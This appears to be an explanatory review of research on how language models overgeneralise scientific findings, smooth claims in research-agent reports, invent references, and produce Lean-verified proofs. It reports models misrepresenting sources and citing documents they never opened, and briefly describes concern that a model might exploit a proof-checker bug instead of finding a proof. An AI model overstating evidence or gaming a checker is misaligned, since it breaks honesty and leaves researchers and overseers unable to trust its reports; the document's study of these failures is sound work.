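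### Models against expert writers

For the full-length articles, the models' summaries contained generalised conclusions significantly more often than the articles themselves, while the expert summaries did not. The odds that a model's summary contained one were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's summary (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

Peters and Chin-Yee describe the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference because it treats odds as probabilities. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For ChatGPT-4o, generalised conclusions went from 20% of abstracts to 65% of summaries, so they became 3.25 times as likely, but their odds went from 20/80 to 65/35, which is 7.4 times as high. If 40% of the expert summaries had generalised conclusions (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 4.85 would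 mean that 76% of the models' summaries had them, which is less than twice the experts' rate.

The gap also depended heavily on the model. Converting the coefficients in the paper's regression table gives odds ratios, relative to the experts, of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo (accessed through its API), 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

The experts were a demanding comparison because they were specialists writing for other specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press officers, who have more reason to hype a finding, might do worse.

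### Which models and which instructions

The next table gives the excess of generalised summaries for each model on the 100 medical abstracts, with the four older models first. A dash means the researchers did not try that prompt.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | – | – |
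| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

Peters and Chin-Yee count six of the ten models as generalising significantly more than the abstracts did. None of the six is a version of Claude, so they suggest using Claude to summarise science. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an excess of 20, close to the 21 for ChatGPT-4.5, which is one of the six. ChatGPT-4.5's p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) was 0.047, above the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers had set to allow for multiple tests.

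They also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. That holds for LLaMA, whose excess rose from 31 to 69, and for Claude, whose excess rose from −1 to 11 and then 20. The excess for OpenAI's models rose from 30 to 45, then fell to 21.

Across all the models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times as high when the researchers told the models to avoid inaccuracies as when they simply asked for a summary. DeepSeek's excess rose from 26 to 67, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The researchers tried just one wording of this instruction, so the result may not hold for other requests for accuracy.

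Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token, also made a large difference. At a temperature of 0, the model nearly always picks the most probable token. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, which many people assume to be ChatGPT's default. Programmers can change the setting, but many chat products do not let users do so.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest several explanations for these patterns but tested none of them. They suggest that the accuracy prompt may have caused something like "ironic rebound", in which people who try not to think of something end up thinking of it. For the newer models, they suggest that later training may have disrupted earlier skills, or that human raters may reward confident answers that apply to many people. To support the idea about raters, they note that ChatGPT-4.5, then available only as a research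 preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. One model is weak evidence, particularly since two finished products, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, overgeneralised even less.

### What the count measures

The three forms overlap. A generic is in the present tense by definition, and a recommendation nearly always is, so in practice a text counts as generalised if it states any result in the present tense.

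For the older models, Peters and Chin-Yee break down the shifts for eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of summaries that widened a conclusion equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present. Switches from quantified claims to generics were usually more common (51 against 41 for GPT-4 Turbo with the plain request), presumably because some of those abstracts already had another claim in the present tense. The headline figures are in effect a count of changed tenses, and a summary like the one of the dulaglutide trial counts the same as one that only replaced "did not" with "does not".

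Tense is partly a matter of house style. Leading medical journals commonly report results in the past tense, and only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had generalised conclusions, compared with 88 of the 100 abstracts from the other journals. The older models added almost no generalised conclusions when summarising this second group. With the plain request, the excess was 3 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, −2 for Claude 2 and −5 for LLaMA 2. The researchers tested the newer models only on medical texts. The finding is therefore mainly about medicine, where models rewrote carefully limited conclusions in the generalised form already common in *Nature* and *Science*.

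### How people and models read the wider claim

A change of tense matters only if it changes how people read a conclusion. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested this with 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Participants read 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent papers. Each conclusion appeared as a generic for some participants ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense for others, and with "might" or "the study suggests" for the rest. Participants used five-point scales to rate, among other things, how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was.

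On average, readers rated past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than generic ones for how widely they applied, and hedged versions 0.30 points lower. So readers think generic claims apply more widely, though the difference is modest.

The larger problem may be that scientists and the public read the same sentence differently. When asked how widely generics applied, psychologists gave ratings 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers gave ratings 0.48 points lower. A researcher who writes "statins reduce the risk" with the limits of the trials in mind may not realise that a patient will take it to cover nearly everyone.

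Peters and colleagues also put the questions to two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and collected 50 sets of answers from each. Both models rated generics as more widely applicable than laypeople did, and as much more credible (by a full point for ChatGPT-5). Another question was which wording would best report a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests that" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time and said in one answer that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", as people did.

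Such ratings do not show that a model believes anything, as Peters and colleagues stress, and 50 answers from one model are not like answers from 50 people. Still, ChatGPT-5's preference for generics matches how ChatGPT-4o wrote its summaries.

The ratings also suggest that careful wording need not make a conclusion seem much less credible. Compared with generics, past-tense conclusions scored 0.05 points higher for credibility, while hedged ones scored 0.14 points lower. This gives some support to Peters and Chin-Yee's proposal that developers add a hidden instruction to use the past tense whenever someone asks for a summary of a study.

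### Faithful to which text?

Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries by how faithful they were to the original. They did not check whether the wider claims were true or justified, and they accept that generalising is necessary in science. Enoxaparin, for example, may well prevent clots better than aspirin in most such patients. Doctors read research to find out what works, and if a summary is entirely in the past tense, they have to generalise from the results themselves.

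Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that abstracts are among the most compressed and guarded parts of a paper, so almost any attempt to explain what the results mean will look like an error by comparison. Researchers also go well beyond their data in their discussion sections. Readers want some of that interpretation in a summary, but the study cannot separate reasonable inferences from exaggerations.

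The objection is strong where only the tense has changed, but weaker for the dulaglutide summary, which left out facts readers need to interpret the trial for themselves. The Journal Watch experts also write to be useful, but their summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles did.

Some evidence also suggests that authors are more careful in their discussions than in their abstracts. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used the OpenAI model GPT-OSS 120B to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly authors stated their main result in different parts of 14,149 articles from eight journals, all from one publisher. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the other two, from the humanities and social sciences, the sections differed little. Thelwall did not compare the model's ratings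 with those of human readers. Grawitch could still be right that discussions range more widely, because the ratings covered the strength of the main claim and not the amount of speculation around it.

Thelwall's own concern is that models may have only a paper's abstract, because many papers are behind paywalls. Even a faithful summary of the abstract would then be more confident than the authors were in the full text. This is an inference from the ratings, since Thelwall did not compare what models write from abstracts with what they write from whole papers.

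Abstracts may also contain fewer hedges than they used to. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared the abstracts of 44,946 machine-learning papers from four conferences, from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The frequency of hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The average abstract is 177 words long, so this is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. The frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" barely changed.

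Jang and colleagues think that authors' use of models explains the fall in hedging. They argue that a change in research norms would have made assertive words more common too. But they compared two periods without identifying which authors had used a model, and a change in norms could affect hedges alone. Thelwall cites earlier research which found that hedging in the journal *Science* declined between 1997 and 2021, so at least part of the trend may be older than ChatGPT.

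### Tests of newer models

The ten models in the original test are now old. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the same shifts, but used only one text, Peters and Chin-Yee's own article. Larger tests of 2026 models measure related problems in other ways.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Readers who did not know who wrote each summary preferred the human one 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. On five-point scales, they rated the human summaries an average of 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness. But they rated GPT-5.4's and Claude's summaries 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones for coherence, even though they found them less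 faithful. The faithfulness ratings cover every kind of unfaithfulness, so they do not show how much of the gap comes from overgeneralisation.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) come closer to the original question in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They tested research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. They call a claim "smoothed" if the sources support part of it but the whole claim is stronger or broader than the sources justify. For example, one report claimed that a method of training models on data from separate institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem that the institutions' data differ. The cited research showed that the method helps, but that performance still falls as the differences grow.

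Their scoring system, which is itself built from language models, works in steps. It extracts the main conclusions from a report. For each conclusion it searches the cited documents twice, once for support and once for anything that limits or contradicts the claim. It then sorts this evidence by topic, and a judge model scores the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe. These are the results for the largest of their four sets of questions:

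| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because human scorers did not always agree with the judge model or with each other. Two people scored 73 of the claims, and one of them agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more. But the differences between systems are large, and severe smoothing was rare in most systems.

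Claude models were the most faithful in Peters and Chin-Yee's test, but here they smoothed about twice as many claims as OpenAI's models did. A model's record on one kind of summary therefore doesn't reliably predict its record on another. The two tasks are too different for these results to show that Claude has become worse.

The agents often cited documents they had not opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna worked from search-result snippets with a median length of 585 characters. A snippet is even less likely than an abstract to include a study's limitations.

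Singha Roy and colleagues then tried two remedies, separately and together: giving the model the full text of the documents it had cited, with web search turned off, and instructing it to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The table shows the share of claims that still scored 3 or more.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Web search with instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
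| Full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

Together the remedies removed more than half of the smoothed claims. The reports became 30–40% longer, partly because stating limitations takes space. The instructions helped here, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy prompt had made things worse. The two studies used different wording, models and tasks, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results. Plausibly, though, an instruction to respect the evidence works best when the model has access to that evidence.

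### When a summary changes a decision

AI summaries of news can also misrepresent the original. Peters and Chin-Yee cite 2025 BBC research that found misrepresentation rates of 15% for GPT models, 17% for Perplexity, 27% for Microsoft's Copilot and 34% for Google's Gemini.

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) in San Diego asked whether such shifts affect what readers do. They had models summarise product reviews and news interviews, then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed between original and summary in 26.42% of cases on average.

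They also gave 70 people either original product reviews or summaries of them. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for people who read the originals. The university and the paper both describe this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, which means the summaries made people about 62% more likely to say they would buy.

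This is an upper estimate of the effect, because the researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. Such changes were rare in an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), where only 1.4–2.2% of review summaries went from negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy.

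The labels are also crude. A peer reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' manuscript objected that many texts mix praise and complaint, while the method assigns each one a single category. Most of the models were small or old, but the newer ones did no better. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 changed the label of 42% and 46% of the news interviews, compared with 22–26% for the four older models.

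## Invented references in research papers: an audit of 111 million citations

Invented references are easier to catch than overstated summaries because a cited work either exists or does not, so researchers can check for them across large collections of papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. They estimate that papers added to these collections in 2025 alone contained about 147,000 references to works that do not exist.

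Three of the collections hold mainly preprints, papers that authors post online before peer review. arXiv covers physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv covers biology; and SSRN covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, which have normally passed peer review.

### Counting references that lead nowhere

Zhao and colleagues' software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large research databases. It found 95.1% of the titles. Many of the rest were websites, news articles or titles the software had extracted badly. The researchers used a small language model to remove the non-academic sources and clean up the titles, then searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched. They looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if the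 work turned up there or if several papers had cited the same title.

A reference that fails all these steps may still be real. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on 2.2 million references from eight leading conferences in AI and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530, which sixteen assistants checked by hand over about a month. More than half (1,301) were real works, 490 were non-academic sources such as websites, and 739 were invalid. Of the invalid ones, 603 could not be traced and 136 had wrong details.

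Nobody could check 111 million references that way, so Zhao and colleagues used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022. They attributed that share to typing errors, obscure books and software failures, and counted only the excess as hallucinated. Suppose that 100 in every 10,000 references used to go unmatched and 139 do now. The estimate is 39 invented references, or 0.39%, but the method cannot identify which of the 139 they are.

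The subtraction assumes that ordinary failures are as common now as before. If authors now cite more works that the databases have not yet indexed, some of the excess references are real. But the method misses any invented reference that borrows a real title, and Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound.

### The rates in August 2025

| Collection | References checked | Estimated share invented | Estimated number that month |
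|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data stop in August 2025, so Zhao and colleagues reached the full-year figure of 146,932 by assuming that the trends continued to December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked only a random tenth of the papers. That sample averages fewer than 300,000 references a month, and 0.27% of those would be about 800, so the figure of 8,140 must have been scaled up to the whole archive.

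The invented references are spread thinly across many papers. In arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The other collections show the same pattern, so a few wholly fake papers cannot account for the rise. More plausibly, many authors used lists of references suggested by a model, most of which were real, and did not check every one.

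The evidence linking invented references to AI use is indirect, because authors rarely say where they got a reference. Zhao and colleagues estimated AI use from the wording of arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more signs of AI writing had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. A correlation of that size accounts for about a fifth of the variation in invented references between subfields. This is consistent with models being a major cause, but other causes may also contribute.

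The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the later arrival of AI search and research assistants, which collect references as well as polish prose. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led a separate audit in *The Lancet*, points to the 100 to 200 days biomedical papers take to go from submission to publication. That cannot be the whole explanation, because invented references also rose in preprints, which have no such wait.

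### A much lower count from the same archive

Topaz's team used a stricter method to search PubMed Central. According to Badalova and Mayr's *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the team checked 97.1 million references that had an identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication). They counted a reference as fabricated only if its identifier led to a different work and its title was missing from the main databases. Between January 2023 and February 2026, they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for August 2025 alone.

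Both numbers could be accurate for what each team counted. The *Lancet* audit excluded references with no identifier, and its team estimated how many flagged references were truly fabricated but not how many fabricated ones it had missed, as *Practical Neurology* notes. Zhao and colleagues counted more broadly and may have included real works. The true number for biomedicine is therefore very uncertain, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

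The upward trend is much less uncertain. The *Lancet* audit found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in an average of 0.89% of conference papers from 2020 to 2024, and in 1.61% in 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 confirmed invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's SIGCSE conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

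### How a model writes a convincing reference

A NeurIPS 2025 paper cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*, 2023. Xu and colleagues could find no such article. A language model could produce such a reference by filling each part with something that often appears in that position, such as common surnames, a recent year, a title in the field's vocabulary, and a likely journal. Each part is plausible, but the combination may not exist, and the full references for most real papers appear only rarely in the training text.

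Famous papers are the exception, because thousands of reference lists repeat their titles. Xu and colleagues found that models gave the same well-known titles across runs, while the invented titles changed. Newer works, which appear less often in training data, fare worst. Of the references that models dated to 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated to 2025. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" works. All ten did worse on the recent works, by 19 percentage points overall.

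How often models invent references depends heavily on the test. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in 40 areas of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. But a model that can recall only 12 papers has to guess the rest when asked for 30, so these rates reflect forced guessing more than ordinary use.

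Naser reports hallucination rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These are probably too high, because much of what Naser counts as hallucination is a real paper with garbled details. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a real work and called everything below 80 hallucinated. More than half of the references below 80 scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model look up 75 of these on the web, and 71 were real. If all references in that band count as real, the rates fall to between 9% and 24%, with Haiku 4.5 at 22.8%.

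Naser also gave the models the same topics without asking for references, and their 3,030 answers contained none. Naser concludes that asking for references causes the models to invent them. Topaz's experience suggests otherwise. Topaz told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, about using a chat tool to polish a commentary and checking all the references over several rounds. A journal editor then queried a reference that the tool had added and the checks had missed.

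Asking a model to check the list may not help. Xu and colleagues gave each of their 13 models 100 references, half valid and half invalid, and asked it to judge each one. On average the models were right 38% of the time, whereas random guessing would give 50%. Only Baidu's ERNIE did better than chance, at 56%, and it did so by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. A score below chance suggests that the examples were deceptive. Some invalid references in the researchers' collection were famous papers under slightly wrong titles, which a model could mistake for the correct ones.

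Checking whether several models produce the same title works better. In Naser's data, 95.6% of titles produced by three or more models matched a real work, compared with 16.5% of titles produced by only one. This is because different models have learned about the same real papers, but each tends to invent different fake ones. However, this filter would discard many real but obscure papers.

Looking references up in a database is even more reliable. Librarian Aaron Tay reports that specialised academic search tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from turning on web search, but they accessed it through an outside service that may not have activated the companies' full search tools.

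### Who cites invented works, and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues cannot say which references are invented, but they can still compare the people behind them, by giving each unmatched reference a probability. In the example above, 39 of 139 unmatched references were excess, so each has a 28% chance of being invented. Their model for any trait *y*, such as the number of papers an author had published before, is

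*y* = α + field + month + β*p* + θ*q* + ε

Here *p* is the probability that a reference is invented, and *q* is the probability that it is an ordinary matching failure. They sum to one for an unmatched reference, and both are zero for a matched one. The quantity of interest is β, the difference associated with invention after adjusting for field, month and ordinary matching failures.

In papers with invented references, the last authors had published much less before 2023 than those in similar papers: 62% less in arXiv, 63% less in bioRxiv, 73% less in SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central. By 2025 these last authors were publishing about as much as the others. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of invented references. Newcomers know the literature less well, so they are less likely to notice a false title, and a small team has fewer people who might notice it.

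Invented references often list invented authors. When the listed authors are real researchers, they have 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. They are also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names, though Zhao and colleagues call that evidence suggestive.

They suspect that models also favour prominent authors when suggesting real works, because the genuine references in affected papers show the same bias. Naser's results also suggest this, since the real papers that models named had median citation counts of several hundred or more, against 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields. But *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers all researchers who adopt models, reports that adopters did not cite well-cited works more and were 11.9% more likely to cite books. Perhaps the bias is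 stronger among people who use a model's list unchanged than among those who use models to search more widely.

### What moderators and reviewers let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions for basic scholarly standards but do not systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025 an estimated 2.2% of the references in these were invented, several times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, so many more manuscripts got in than were turned away that 78.8% of the invented references passed.

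Peer review removed few hallucinated references. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Some of these may be real works missing from the databases, which editors would have been right to keep. The rate of hallucinated references showed no clear trend with a journal's influence, except that it was markedly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and markedly higher in the least influential tenth.

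Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers helps explain this. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Among all respondents, 41.5% admitted to pasting reference data into their papers without checking it. These habits are older than ChatGPT and also spread human errors. Sixteen papers cited a well-known article, "AugMix", under the same wrong title, an error the researchers traced to a faulty "cite" button on a conference website.

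### Does a false reference make a paper wrong?

Most references in a paper have little bearing on its findings. An introduction may cite five studies to show that a problem is important, and the experiment would be just as sound if it cited four. *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* quotes an academic who regards invented references as "very much typos" that leave the conclusions unchanged. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, disagrees. If authors plainly did not check what a model wrote, Dietterich said in a statement quoted by 404 Media, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

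Two recent retractions show that either can be right. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* withdrew a commentary on immune tissue around the ageing brain because most of its dozen or so references could not be found. According to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, the authors had the PubMed numbers of the articles they meant to cite and asked Microsoft's Copilot to format them as references. The sources may well have existed, and Copilot replaced them with invented ones. Two months earlier the *Journal of Medical Ethics* had withdrawn an article whose author had used AI to find and understand the sources. The journal also found evidence that somebody had manipulated the article's peer review.

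On average, an invented reference is a warning about the rest of the paper, but it doesn't prove that the results are wrong. The higher rate among arXiv's rejected manuscripts also suggests such a link. The danger is greatest in review articles, where the cited studies are the evidence, and doctors' guidelines draw on these reviews. According to Topaz, reviews had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, against 10.6 for other articles, partly because their reference lists are longer. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that when citations serve as data, as they do in reviews, inventing one can count as misconduct under US federal rules.

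### Real references that do not support the claim

A larger limitation is that the audit can't detect when a real study is cited for something it did not find, such as the evening-walks trial being cited for a claim about blood pressure. Zhao and colleagues think such misused references are more common than invented ones.

Older evidence strongly supports them. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 review by Jergas of studies that compared medical papers with the sources they quote. About 25% of the quotations were wrong, and 12% had major errors. That is more than forty times the estimated rate of invented references in PubMed Central, and people made these errors without language models.

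Liu and colleagues built a test of whether models can catch such errors and gave it to eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The test has 1,453 citations, each paired with the passage it relies on. About a third are correct, and the rest have one of nine kinds of error, such as a changed number, a reversed finding or an overgeneralisation. The models had most trouble with errors that depend on meaning, such as a claim that is broader than the evidence or only partly supported. Letting the models reason before answering raised their average score by 13 points out of 100 for naming the kind of error, but by only 1.4 points for judging whether a citation was correct.

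Researchers introduced many of the test's citation errors on purpose, so the test doesn't measure how common such errors are in published papers. The older medical figures don't show whether models have made them more common. Models' tendency to broaden conclusions is a reason to expect that they have, but measuring the change would require a comparison over time like Zhao and colleagues', with a person or a program reading the cited works.

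### Penalties and screening

In May 2026 arXiv announced that authors who submit unchecked model output risk a year's suspension. Steinn Sigurðsson, its scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist or a chatbot's instructions left in the text. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible. After the year is up, some authors remain restricted until they have submitted, typically three times, work that has passed peer review elsewhere. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Both large audits end before the announcement, so they cannot show whether the rule works.

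Conferences have moved from uncertainty about invented references to rejecting papers that contain them. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) describes how the NeurIPS board seemed unsure what to do when an outside analysis found invented references in 53 papers accepted for the 2025 conference. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, treats such references as a breach of its code of ethics and rejects the papers without review. The language-technology conference ACL found them in more than 100 papers it had accepted for 2026, and sends affected papers back through normal resubmission. EMNLP, a related conference, has the detection company GPTZero screen every reference in every submission. Senior members of the programme committee check what the software flags, and a single unverifiable reference can get all of a paper's authors barred from the 2026 and 2027 conferences.

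When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had not corrected or retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Some journals now screen papers before publication. The *Science* journals use automated tools, and a spokesperson said they had found no invented references in their published papers.

Human checks like EMNLP's are essential because the available tools wrongly flag many sound references. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references from three documents, after confirming that 71 of the references were sound and 33 were invented or otherwise faulty.

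| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Nearly a third of the references in that test were faulty, but invented references are far rarer in ordinary papers, so false alarms are a much bigger problem there. At PubMed Central's estimated rate, 10,000 references would include 27 invented ones. If RefChecker performed as it did in the test, it would catch about 26 of them but also flag some 5,000 sound references. The test covered three documents, too few to estimate the error rates reliably, and cleaner input would probably improve the results. But even a tool that wrongly flagged 1% of sound references would raise about 100 false alarms while catching those 26 invented ones.

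The databases behind these tools increasingly contain invented works. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports that researchers from Samsung and the University of Warsaw found 1,655 records on Zenodo, a public archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, under names that models often invent, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The records have genuine DOIs, and Google Scholar indexes such works without verifying them. Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of titles that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. Once several papers have copied an invented title, it can pass the last step of the team's audit.

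## AI-made research with and without a mechanical check

A program can look up a reference in a database, but no database lists which arguments are sound or which experiments took place. Mathematical proofs are an exception, because a computer can check every step if someone writes the proof in a suitable language. In 2026, models from the same companies produced both a proof that experts accepted within a day and research papers that reported work nobody had done.

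### How a proof checker works

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. People announce proofs of it every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

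Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a statement works like a specification, and a proof is an object that has to meet it. A small program called the kernel checks whether it does. According to lecture notes from MIT, only the kernel needs to be trusted, and everything else, including code from language models, is "untrusted search". A model can guess freely because the kernel examines only the finished proof.

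The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. An essay could cite the first forty values and say that the pattern clearly continues, and many readers would agree. A Lean proof must cover every *n*, so forty examples aren't enough. A writer can mark a gap in the proof with the word "sorry" and carry on, but Lean then lists the gap among the proof's assumptions.

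### From release to certificate in a day

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November, after volunteers had answered four questions:

- **Is the formal statement correct?** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof.
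- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- **Does the code prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, all accepted it.

The volunteers used several checkers because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. This became urgent in 2026, when AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, though Breitner had not seen one try without being asked. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, including one Breitner built, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent.

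Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors. A shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long and posted on 25 November, passed six checkers in five hours.

Formal proofs can now be produced much faster than before. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken AI 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can verify their own papers.

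### What the checker leaves to people

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would discover this mistake when they could not prove the statement. But if a mistake made the statement easier to prove, the proof would pass the check and the mistake might go unnoticed.

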